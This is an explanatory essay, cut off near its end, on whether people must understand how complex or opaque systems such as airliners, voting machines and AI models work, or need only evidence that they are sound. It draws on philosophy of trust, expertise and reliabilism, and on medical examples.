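# Must people understand how a complex system works, or only know that it has been shown to be sound?

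## What is the difference between knowing that a system is sound and knowing how it works?

People depend every day on complex systems they could not explain, such as aircraft, medicines, voting machines and banking software. Whether and when this is reasonable is a question for epistemology (the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief), and a practical one for engineers, regulators and courts. It is an old question about machines and experts, but it has become more pressing as computers have begun to reach results in ways that even their makers cannot follow, so much of the recent dispute concerns artificial intelligence (AI). The dispute rests on a distinction between knowing that a system is sound, meaning free of serious flaws for the purposes people use it for, and knowing how it works.

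An airliner's passenger, pilot, mechanic and certifier each know different things about it, and none of them knows the whole aircraft. The passenger knows what it is for, that airliners rarely crash, and that some public authority has to approve them, but probably not much else. The pilot knows how the aircraft behaves, including the speed at which it stalls, the crosswind in which it may land, and what each warning means and how to respond. The pilot also knows the main systems in outline, but could not repair a fuel pump. The mechanic can repair the pump, knows how its parts act on one another, and can tell what will happen if a valve sticks, but may not know how the flight computers work. The certifier is an engineer who judges for the aviation authority whether the design may carry passengers. The certifier knows which tests and analyses support the claim that the aircraft is safe, what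 they assume and what they cover, but relies on the manufacturer's specialists for much of the detail.

All of them are stakeholders, meaning anyone with something at stake in a system: its makers, operators, users, checkers and regulators, and the people it affects, such as those who live under the flight path. The pilot has plenty of overview knowledge, which means knowing what a system is for, where its limits lie, how it is known to fail and what evidence supports it, but not how it produces its results. The passenger has a little of this knowledge, and the certifier is strongest on the evidence. The mechanic has an understanding of internals, at least for the pump. This means knowing how the parts and their interactions produce the behaviour, well enough to say what would happen if they changed. Someone who can name every part but cannot say what would happen without one of them does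 not have this understanding.

The certifier's work is meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property such as safety. Engineers sometimes set out the grounds for this confidence in an assurance case (or a safety case, if the property is safety), a structured argument from evidence that the system has the property in a stated setting. A reason to doubt such a claim is called a defeater. Some defeaters contradict the claim, as a crash of the same type of aircraft might. Others weaken the evidence for it. If the gauges used to test a wing turn out to have been faulty, the tests are no longer good evidence that the wing is strong, even though nobody has found it to be weak.

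Reliance also differs from trust. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform as needed. To trust a person or organization is to rely on them and also believe that they are competent and have good will or commitment, so their failure can count as betrayal. A passenger relies on a plane's wing and may trust the airline. If the wing cracks, the passenger may well have a complaint against an airline that skipped inspections, but not against the wing itself.

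### Three questions about one system

People often confuse the questions of whether a system is sound, how it works, and why it gave a particular result. A good answer to one can leave the others unanswered. A clockmaker may understand every wheel of an unsound clock that loses ten minutes a day. The owner of a better clock may have checked it against a time signal for years, and so have good evidence that it is sound, without knowing how it works. Investigators of an engine failure already know how jet engines work, but they need to find out why this one stopped on this flight.

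An explanation here means an account given to a person of why a system produced a result or how it generally behaves. Interpretability is the degree to which people can follow a system's actual internal workings, and the word also refers to the research that tries to make this possible. An explanation can be clear and satisfying but bear little relation to those workings.

An outsider's access to a system limits which questions they can answer about it. With black-box access, they can only give the system inputs and see its outputs, which is enough to check a clock against a time signal. Finding a worn wheel in the clock requires white-box access, which lets them inspect the internals.

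### Functional and mechanistic understanding

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between mechanistic and functional understanding of the same event. Mechanistic understanding concerns parts, processes and immediate causes, while functional understanding concerns purposes and goals, and in practice what a thing does and when it fails to do it. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by the philosopher Andrés Páez (2019), uses this work to discuss explainable AI, the research field that tries to make the results of AI systems intelligible to people. Its example is an alarm clock. The mechanistic explanation for the beeping is that a circuit has connected the buzzer to a power source, and the functional explanation is that the clock's owner set it to wake her at a certain hour.

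Most people appear to find it easier to understand what a system is for than how it works. This functional understanding also gives them a standard for judging the system, which knowledge of the mechanism does not. The wiring diagram of an alarm clock does not settle what the clock ought to do, so only someone who knows what the clock is for can say that it has failed. Judging whether a system is sound therefore requires some functional understanding.

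Functional understanding of an AI model means knowing its purpose and how its outputs vary with its inputs. Several popular tools provide just this. LIME, for example, makes small changes to an input and records how the decision changes, without examining the computation in between. Páez thinks that settling for this partly gives up on explaining why a model does what it does. Generalisations drawn from changing inputs have a weak inductive base, whereas knowing how the model works would let a person reason about cases that nobody has tried. Páez also points to dataset shift, where patterns in past data stop holding in new cases, so a model with an excellent record might soon start making more errors. And if a decision does harm, past accuracy alone is not enough to establish who is to blame.

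Dataset shift does show that a good record can go out of date. It is less clear that only understanding can catch the problem, since by Páez's own account most existing remedies focus on accuracy and ignore whether anyone can understand the model. Páez also allows exceptions, such as a system that recommends books. Its owner and users may be content with recommendations that suit them, because a bad one does little harm and investigating how the system works would not be worth the effort.

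In the same essay, Páez argues that understanding why a system gave a particular result requires some understanding of the system. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth knows why the earth is warming, but cannot say what an eruption the size of Krakatoa's would do to global temperatures, because they don't understand how the atmosphere behaves. The understanding need not be complete or literally true. A subway map, for example, gets the distances wrong but still shows how the network connects. If this is right, why a system gave a particular result and how it works in general are distinct questions, but a serious answer to the first draws on the second. The argument does not tie the question of whether the system is sound as closely to either.

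Overview knowledge combines functional understanding with knowledge of the system's limits and the evidence for it. The blog post *Drexler quote* (2007) reproduces a remark about scientific fields by the engineer K. Eric Drexler that partly illustrates this kind of knowledge. Drexler distinguishes between knowing what a field is about, knowing its content well enough to tell when one needs an answer from it, and being able to work out the answers oneself. The first two take far less time to acquire than mastery, and they let engineers avoid trouble in neighbouring fields, provided they assume the worst about whatever they do not know. Drexler calls a designer who hopes that some poorly understood effect will rescue the design "an intellectual hazard".

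### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are not good at telling which kind of understanding they have. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. They first taught participants to rate their understanding of a mechanism from 1 to 7. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* says the training used a crossbow, with sample explanations to show what low, middling and high ratings meant. The participants then rated their understanding of items such as a zip and a can opener. There were 48 items, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect. For four of them, participants wrote out step by step how the thing works and then rated themselves again. Next they were given a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer, and finally they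 read an expert's explanation.

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski 2009) reports that ratings dropped strongly and that many participants were shocked at how little they had known. The later ratings concerned what participants had known at the outset, so what they learned from the expert could not raise them. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. They found it much weaker or absent when they asked about facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that the effect is more specific than general overconfidence.

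Keil suggests four fairly mundane causes, which Ylikoski summarises. When people can see an object, they can read off relations between its parts and mistake this for knowledge they hold in memory. Someone who understands what a car's brakes do may feel they also understand the brake lines and pads. People find it hard to test their own understanding when they have little idea what a complete explanation would look like. And they seldom have to produce explanations, so they have few past failures to learn from.

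Another possible explanation is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested this by asking 329 students to rate how well they understood 41 devices on a seven-point scale. Half saw each device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones, and the gap appeared for every device except the spray bottle. Students were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups presumably knew about the same amount. Seeing the parts probably led students to rate whether they knew what goes on inside a device rather than whether they could use it. However, the ratings do not measure what the students actually knew. Rozenblit and Keil thought this confusion played only a small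 part in their own results, where the instructions had made clear which kind of understanding they meant.

*Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* replicates the drop for political policies with a much larger sample than earlier studies had. Wilson found that the drop spread to devices participants had not explained and partly lasted for a week. It is less certain which kinds of knowledge the illusion affects. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found it for familiar film plots, contrary to the 2002 result, but in one design the illusion disappeared once common procedures were added to the items. Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average on a second try. Wilson mentions this as a rival explanation that earlier experiments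 had not tested directly. Regression seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, because it should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, and there is no obvious reason for it to lower ratings for zips but not for recipes.

Ylikoski argues that scientists, who must judge work far outside their own specialities, are prone to the same illusion, though this is a hypothesis and not an experimental finding. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, calls lay understanding of mechanisms coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that professional scientists may not be so different. People can still reasonably use a zip, or ride a bicycle and notice that its chain has come loose, without fully understanding how it works. But the experiments suggest that people's feeling of understanding a system is poor evidence that they understand it.

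### Epistemic opacity

Someone who doesn't know how a zip works can take it apart or look it up. The philosopher Paul Humphreys was interested in cases where those remedies fail. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all its epistemically relevant elements. Which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process and, to some extent, on the person. For example, a step in a proof may matter to one mathematician and be too trivial to mention for another. By this definition, nearly every device is opaque to nearly everyone, though a good manual may be enough to remove the opacity.

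Humphreys therefore adds a stronger notion. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of the relevant elements. Humphreys argues that most computer simulations are opaque to human beings in this way, because the computations are so fast and complex that no individual or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. A large simulation therefore contains parts that nobody understands. Nobody understands the whole airliner either, but different people understand different parts of it, so one can look for somebody who knows any given part.

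This leaves open whether users need to know about those stretches. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disputed the same point about scientific instruments, namely whether the user must know what happens between input and output to know that the display shows something real.

Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from a shortcoming of the person, such as a lack of skill or the limits of human nature, as the usual accounts hold. If so, better training would not remove it. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) argues that opacity is not peculiar to computers, since people can track what goes into many of their own brain processes and what comes out, but have no access to what happens in between. The post adds that "sympathy" was for a very long time the word for mechanisms, in nature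 and in the mind, whose beginning and end were visible but whose middle was not.

This report uses "opaque system" slightly more broadly than Humphreys does, to mean a system in which a person cannot follow how inputs lead to outputs because the process is secret, too complex or both. A company can end the secrecy by publishing its code, but the code may still be too complex for readers to follow.

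### Three positions

One view is that assurance is enough. A person may rely on a system when there is good evidence that it is sound for the purpose, even if nobody can say how it works. Computational reliabilism, a version of this view for algorithms, holds that belief in an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anybody understands its workings.

Others hold that people who rely on a system must understand it, at least when the stakes are high. A doctor who acts on a machine's diagnosis should understand something of how the machine reached it, since the doctor makes the decision and has to answer for it. Páez leans this way for medical and parole decisions, but does not expect doctors or parole officers to become computer scientists.

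The remaining position is that someone must understand the system, though not everyone. The passenger does not need to know about fuel pumps as long as mechanics and designers do, and as long as the passenger, or someone acting for them, can tell competent specialists from incompetent ones. *Running on Empty?*, a review in a psychology journal, describes children and adults doing something similar, making up for their thin knowledge of mechanisms by working out who the experts are and judging their explanations.

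## When is it reasonable to rely on something one does not understand?

Identifying the experts helps only if an expert's word can give people a good reason to believe what they cannot check themselves. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it can. He lists beliefs for which he has no evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them.

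Suppose a structural engineer has evidence that a bridge will carry lorries, and a lorry driver has none. On Hardwig's account, if the driver has good reason to think that the engineer has good reason to believe this, then the driver has good reason to believe it too. This kind of reason is unusual because the driver's evidence is about the engineer, who has carried out the necessary inquiry, and does not strengthen the case for the bridge. Any chain of such reasons must end with somebody who holds the evidence itself. Hardwig counts the driver's belief as rational even if the driver could never learn to follow the calculations, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and would become more so as the culture learned more.

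It follows that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A patient who reads up on a heart condition and then overrules the cardiologist replaces a tested opinion with a crude one. Patients may raise objections, but Hardwig thinks they must let the expert decide whether the objections are any good. He allows that signs that an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues can justify refusing to defer. He also thinks the layperson should suspend belief, if possible, when the experts are divided.

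### A result that nobody could vouch for alone

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics article with 99 authors, which reported an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and that about 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then analysed the data and isolated 47 events involving charmed particles from 300,000 interesting ones. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither the experimentalists nor the theorists could have designed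 and built the equipment.

Hardwig offers two accounts of who knows such a result. Perhaps individuals can know it "vicariously", without having the evidence or fully understanding what they know. Or perhaps only the community of physicists knows it, so that each member may say "we know" but not "I know". This second account keeps the old idea that a knower must understand the claim and hold the evidence for it, but allows the knower to be a group. Hardwig finds a third option, that nobody knows the result, unattractive because it would mean that much of science is not knowledge. *Group agency and epistemic dependency*, a reply to Hardwig, argues that people can credit a group with a belief without denying it to individuals, because an individual can depend on the group as a source.

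In practice, it may not matter much which account is right, since the result is worth acting on either way. The example still counts against the view that people must understand whatever they rely on when the stakes are high. If reasonable reliance always required understanding, the physicists could not reasonably have relied on their own article. An airliner's certification is similar, since probably nobody holds all the evidence that the aircraft is safe.

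### Relying on a machine and trusting its makers

Hardwig remarks that even rationality rests on trust, but does not examine what trust is. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting someone, which means counting on their good will, from merely relying on their habits, fear or self-interest. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but he would not have let them down. Similarly, people may have to keep relying on a local shop for food after they have stopped trusting it because somebody poisoned food there. They may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

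An ordinary machine, like the aircraft's wing, has no good will, so people can only rely on it, not trust it. They often both rely on its makers and trust them. Baier's shopkeeper wants to protect his profits, and customers can rely on that to make him take precautions. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this does not cost him profits. Most buyers of commercial products are probably in much the same position. Those who rely on the profit motive need to know that selling an unsafe product would cost the company money, whereas those who trust the company need to know how it behaves when safety is expensive.

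Baier also describes trusting as handing over something one values, with some discretion about how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. A software company arguably oversteps in the same way if it changes what its product does without asking, even if the new version works perfectly. Proof that the system is sound would not show that the company was entitled to make the change.

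### Trust in impersonal systems

People also rely on systems, such as a currency or air traffic control, without being able to name anyone responsible for them. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann saw trust as a way to cope with complexity. The future holds more possibilities than anyone can consider, so people act as if some of them will not happen. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, quotes Luhmann's remark that someone with no trust at all could not even get up in the morning. Luhmann distinguished trust in persons from trust in systems, and money was a leading example of the latter. Anyone who accepts a banknote expects strangers to accept it later, and needs no opinion of their characters. People who trust a system in this way also expect its internal controls to work, though few of those who depend on the controls could inspect them.

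In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the sociologist Anthony Giddens used "expert systems" to mean the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that shape people's surroundings, not the computer programs. A person who climbs the stairs at home relies on the knowledge of architects and builders while understanding little of it. Most of this reliance involves no contact with the experts, but at certain "access points" people meet a representative of the system, such as a doctor or a flight attendant, whose manner can reassure or alarm them. A calm cabin crew makes passengers feel safer, but that calm is poor evidence about the condition of the engines.

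Luhmann and Giddens mainly explain how people manage to depend on so much that they cannot see. Their accounts do not show when people are right to do so, since a badly run system may be just as familiar as a well-run one and have equally reassuring staff.

### Why more disclosure may not help

The philosopher O'Neill argued in the BBC's Reith Lectures that the aim should be well-placed trust, which goes to people and institutions that deserve it, rather than more trust, since gullible people already trust too much. To place trust well, people need information about what someone is offering and who is offering it, and some means of checking both.

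Publishing more does not necessarily provide this. O'Neill argues that deception, not secrecy, is the enemy of trust, and that disclosure can leave deception untouched or even encourage it. People who know that everything they write will become public may distort the truth, and head teachers may write bland, uninformative reports. Readers then cannot sort through the mass of material unless they already trust somebody to do it for them. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), reads this part of the lectures as saying that trust and transparency are deeply in tension. O'Neill is also sceptical about targets and league tables. If schools' funding depends on exam results, they have reason to choose easier exams, so the published results can improve while the education gets worse.

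The lectures also give a historical argument, which seems weaker. O'Neill observes that reports of mistrust grew in Britain as openness and audit expanded, and suggests that the new methods may be to blame. But O'Neill also doubts that people trust less than before, since they tell pollsters that they distrust hospital consultants but are annoyed when their operations are delayed. If the polls are poor evidence that trust has fallen, they can hardly show that openness reduced it. The argument about checking does not depend on the polls, though. A thousand pages of test results for a medical device are little help to a patient who cannot tell a good test from a bad one. It would be more useful to know who ran the tests and be able to question them.

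### Five ways to choose between experts

The patient still has to decide whose answers to believe. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five sources of evidence. Some philosophers hold that anyone's bare assertion gives a listener some reason to believe it, but this doesn't help the listener choose between conflicting assertions. Suppose a county official has to decide whether to keep using a voting machine. One computer scientist says it is secure, another says an attacker could alter the totals, and the official knows nothing about computer security.

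The official can start with the experts' own arguments. Many of their premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But the official may notice that one expert replies to every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. This is some evidence that the first expert has greater expertise, even if the official cannot tell whether the replies are correct. However, a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can easily give quick, smooth replies without knowing more about the machine.

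Counting the other experts on each side seems safer, but the count means little if they have copied one another. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let H be the claim that the machine is secure, and let X and Y stand for a first and a second expert's believing it. The strength of their combined support for H is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

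Suppose an expert would approve 90% of secure machines and 30% of insecure ones. Approval is then three times as likely if a machine is secure, so an official who began with even odds should be 75% confident after the expert approves it. If a second, equally good expert tests the machine independently and also approves it, the odds triple again and the official's confidence should rise to 90%. If the second expert only repeats the first one's verdict, the figure stays at 75%, and a hundred such followers would not change it. Someone who agrees with the first expert 80% of the time, whether or not the machine is secure, also adds nothing. A second approval should raise the official's confidence only if the second expert might have caught the first one's mistake, either by running separate tests or by examining the first expert's reasons critically.

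Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the greater number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One limit of the calculation is that it treats the first expert's reliability as known. If the official does not know it, well-informed people's choice to follow this expert may be some evidence that the expert is good. But the official often cannot find out how the followers chose or how independent they are.

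Credentials and ratings are also the opinions of other experts, but about the expert rather than the machine. A doctorate in computer security indicates that established people in the field were satisfied with the candidate's methods and knowledge, but not that the field itself is sound. Goldman cites a critique by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found the expertise of mental health professionals scientifically very doubtful despite their many credentials.

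Evidence about interests is often easier for an outsider to get. The official can ask whether the machine's manufacturer is paying one of the experts. Goldman reports a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits but only 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may prefer to sponsor research on their more promising drugs, but the gap is large enough to justify some suspicion. This test fails when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field shares a bias, for instance because everyone in it needs the same funding. An outsider will find a shared bias much harder to notice.

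Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source. A novice can sometimes judge an expert's past answers without the same expertise, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. The official could likewise compare what each expert said about earlier machines with later hand counts of the paper ballots. However, a machine that nobody attacked would pass this check whether or not it was secure, and without paper ballots a successful attack might never be discovered. The official may also have to decide before anyone can assemble a record, just as a juror cannot leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses.

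### Who judges the judges?

All but the last of these methods ultimately rely on someone's judgment, which the official cannot fully assess. Goldman traces this difficulty to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man who is not a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Hardwig thinks it is sensible for a patient to ask other physicians about a cardiologist, but that doing so only extends and refines the patient's dependence on experts. O'Neill finds the same pattern in institutions. Auditors check the accounts, and someone then has to ask whether the auditors are trustworthy, which depends partly on their independence. She thinks the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, and that trust is necessary because every guarantee is incomplete.

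Goldman's treatment of track records partly solves this problem. Laypeople can see for themselves that a car starts after a mechanic has repaired it, or that a spacecraft has landed on the moon. There are so many ways to fail at either task that success is unlikely to be luck, especially if it is repeated. Once a few experts have proved themselves, it is reasonable to place some trust in the people they train and the colleagues they recommend. The chain of recommendations then ends in something a layperson can observe, without anyone needing to understand everything.

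This works better for some systems than for others. Many people can see within days whether a repair has worked. Nobody can observe a comparable record for a nuclear plant's protection against a once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake, and the engineers' success with ordinary reactors is only indirect evidence about that protection. Where failures are rare, delayed or easy to hide, laypeople have to rely more on specialists' judgment, and the regress remains a practical problem.

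### Trust without transparency

None of the methods so far requires the layperson to see inside the system. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) argues that this is normal, since "trust does not demand transparency, and arguably never has". People trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. Soldiers work with dogs whose reasoning they cannot follow, and a pet's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why it behaves as it does. Wood thinks this sort of trust comes from familiarity, and proposes that people who use opaque AI systems in war should see themselves as "handlers". They would be present while developers train the system, try to trick or break it, and learn which situations are likely to cause mistakes.

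Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people's everyday ideas of trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Wood argues that testing could show an opaque weapon to be capable and reliable, and even ethical in an awkward sense if it never attacks when civilians are near, but it is less clear how a machine could be sincere. This use of "trust" is broader than Baier's, for whom reliability and capability would support only reliance.

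The argument shows that people can have good grounds to rely on something opaque. Wood's handler acquires largely overview knowledge, in particular of how the system fails. But familiarity cannot fully replace other evidence. Wood concedes that it does not directly make pet owners good at predicting what their animals will do, which requires some technical knowledge. Unlike a dog's mistake, a mistake in networked software can also spread to many machines at once, and any system may behave unexpectedly in new surroundings. Handlers may also be prone to the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people affected by a system never get to know it as a handler does.

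Another objection is that deference exposes people to domination, meaning that others have power over them and can use it as they please, even if they happen to use it well. Baier points out that trusting people gives them an opportunity to do harm, and that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust just as fellowship does. Hardwig's rule that experts should judge the objections to their own views makes the worry more serious, because the people with the power also decide which complaints count. Hardwig admits this, and finds it disturbing that dependence on experts threatens autonomy, equality and democracy.

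This does not mean everyone must understand the internals. A farmer who knows exactly how a tractor works still depends on the manufacturer if only the manufacturer can unlock the software. The farmer would be better protected by being able to refuse the system, get a second opinion or hold someone responsible for a failure, though each of these may require someone on the farmer's side who understands the system. O'Neill notes that when people cannot opt out of a service, their continued use of it is poor evidence that they trust it. Airline passengers who distrust one company can often fly with another, but voters must use the machines their county bought. Voters therefore have a stronger claim to a check by someone whom neither the county nor the manufacturer controls.

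## Can a good record justify believing a system whose workings are unknown?

Whether a machine's track record is reason enough to believe it depends on what justifies beliefs in general. According to process reliabilism, which Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs, as good eyesight does in daylight. A child who sees a dog in the garden is therefore justified in believing that it is there, although she knows nothing about retinas. In 1980 Laurence BonJour objected that this makes justification too easy. Suppose a man has perfectly accurate clairvoyance but no reason to think so. His beliefs come from a reliable process, yet it seems irrational of him to hold them. A good record would give him a reason to think the process reliable. Similarly, a hospital that buys a reliable diagnostic system still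 needs evidence that the system is reliable.

### Justification from inside and from outside

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied Goldman's idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They start from Humphreys's point that no human can follow all of a large simulation. If scientists had to check every step, they could hardly ever believe a simulation's results. Mathematicians cannot test every whole number, yet they prove statements about all of them by general methods such as induction. Durán and Formanek think scientists can likewise have general grounds for believing a simulation. These include tests of the program against its specification and against the world, the past successes and failures of the methods it uses, and the knowledge of the experts who built it.

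In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the view to algorithms in general. One of his examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers for links between diseases, genes and drugs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. To justify this result from inside, the team would show how the system arrived at it, for example by displaying the links from the drug to proteins that help the virus enter cells. To justify it from outside, they would show that this kind of system usually gets such things right.

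Durán turns these approaches into two definitions. On the inside view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm really reached it that way. On the outside view, which Durán defends, a person is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm. A reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose and "most of the time" refers to a tendency across an appropriate range of cases, not a tally of past results. A smoke alarm that has stayed silent through a year without fires has a perfect tally, but nobody should conclude from this that it will work in a fire.

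Durán adds that developers must have specified, coded and maintained the algorithm with the help of "reliability indicators". These indicators may make an algorithm reliable, or they may only be signs that it is. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat them as evidence of reliability that later findings could overturn. This reading seems better, because a careless amateur could write a reliable program by luck.

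### Three types of reliability indicator

Some indicators concern technical performance, such as error rates, the quality of the data and how well the system handles new conditions. If a program predicts the course of a disease, its developers can compare the predictions with the records of similar patients. Developers can also learn from past failures. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. Durán notes that its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, that operators had not been trained to interpret its cryptic error messages, and that it had no independent safety mechanism to catch a software failure. An inspector could have found most of these faults without tracing the software's calculations.

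Other indicators concern scientific practice, in particular whether the developers have built sound concepts and theories into the system. BenevolentAI uses accepted knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. Durán thinks that if it only looked for patterns in data, its recommendations would deserve less belief until someone had related them to existing knowledge of the disease and tested them in clinical trials.

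The remaining type is social and covers debate, replication, and acceptance or rejection by the relevant communities. After the team published its suggestion about baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses such as herpes, which would be especially dangerous for patients with weak immune systems. The team largely agreed, and research on the drug continued with these limits in mind. Randomised trials later found that it reduced deaths among people in hospital with COVID-19.

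Durán says that no single indicator guarantees reliability and that the importance of each varies with the context. He offers no rule for weighing them or for deciding what to do when they conflict, which is a serious gap. A hospital may well have to judge a system that is very accurate but has little connection to medical theory, and it cannot do that with only a list of indicators.

### A classifier of "criminal" faces

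Durán's main test case is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people whom courts had convicted or the police wanted. The network scored 0.954 on a common measure of accuracy, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the network will score a randomly chosen "criminal" photo higher than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. Guessing would score 0.5, so the result is impressive, but it does not quite mean, as Durán takes it to, that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly.

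Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the original network had detected some real difference between the two sets of photos. They then announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

Durán argues that none of this justifies believing that a given person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws, social conditions and other things the network had no information about. Its inputs were only faces, and its labels recorded what courts and police had done. The score may justify a different belief, that a photo resembles those in one collection more than those in the other. Durán adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing the data and settings that produce it, and that Ptolemy's astronomy made accurate predictions although it was wrong about how the planets move.

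Accuracy can mislead even when the labels are right. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 90% of criminals and 90% of everyone else, and the police use it on 1,000 people, ten of whom are criminals. It will flag nine of the ten criminals, but also 99 of the other 990 people, so only about 8% of the people it flags will be criminals. A program that called everybody innocent would be right 99% of the time but useless. A score can therefore justify believing an output only if it measures what the user wants to know, for cases like the one at hand.

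The case is weaker as an argument against examining how the network works. Durán says that citing the features the network used would be circular, since those features produced the output. But he acknowledges in a footnote that a defender of transparency could use them to show that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant to crime. Someone who learned that it relied on the distance between the eyes or the curve of the mouth would have good reason to distrust it, however high its score.

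### London's argument from medicine

The basis in accepted science that Durán wants may be hard to find in medicine, where the science is often incomplete. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether careful testing has confirmed a system's accuracy than about whether anyone can explain its results. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the relevant causes, but doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

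Treatments based on plausible explanations, on the other hand, have done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. The Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because those taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group.

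In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats in patients who had had a heart attack, but more than doubled their death rate. By the trial's 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. It had seemed obvious that the drugs would save lives, because irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger.

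London also notes that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and that half of those that reach phase III, the last stage of testing before approval, fail. Researchers usually have a theory of why a drug should work, so these failures suggest that such theories are poor evidence that the drug works. The theories may still be of some use, since drugs picked at random might have failed even more often.

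London concludes that choosing a less accurate system puts patients at risk. Unless there is concrete assurance of benefits that make up for this, he writes, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". He does not say that the more accurate system is always the better choice, and he would restrict each system to the specific tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate. In his view, the much-discussed model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk shows why this restriction matters.

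### From accuracy to health

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, accept that unexplained treatments are a powerful argument against banning opaque systems. But they deny that the most accurate system will necessarily do patients the most good. A trial of aspirin measures what happens to people who take it, whereas a test of a diagnostic system usually measures only whether its diagnoses are correct. The patient's recovery also depends on the doctor, who may misread the system's output or ignore it.

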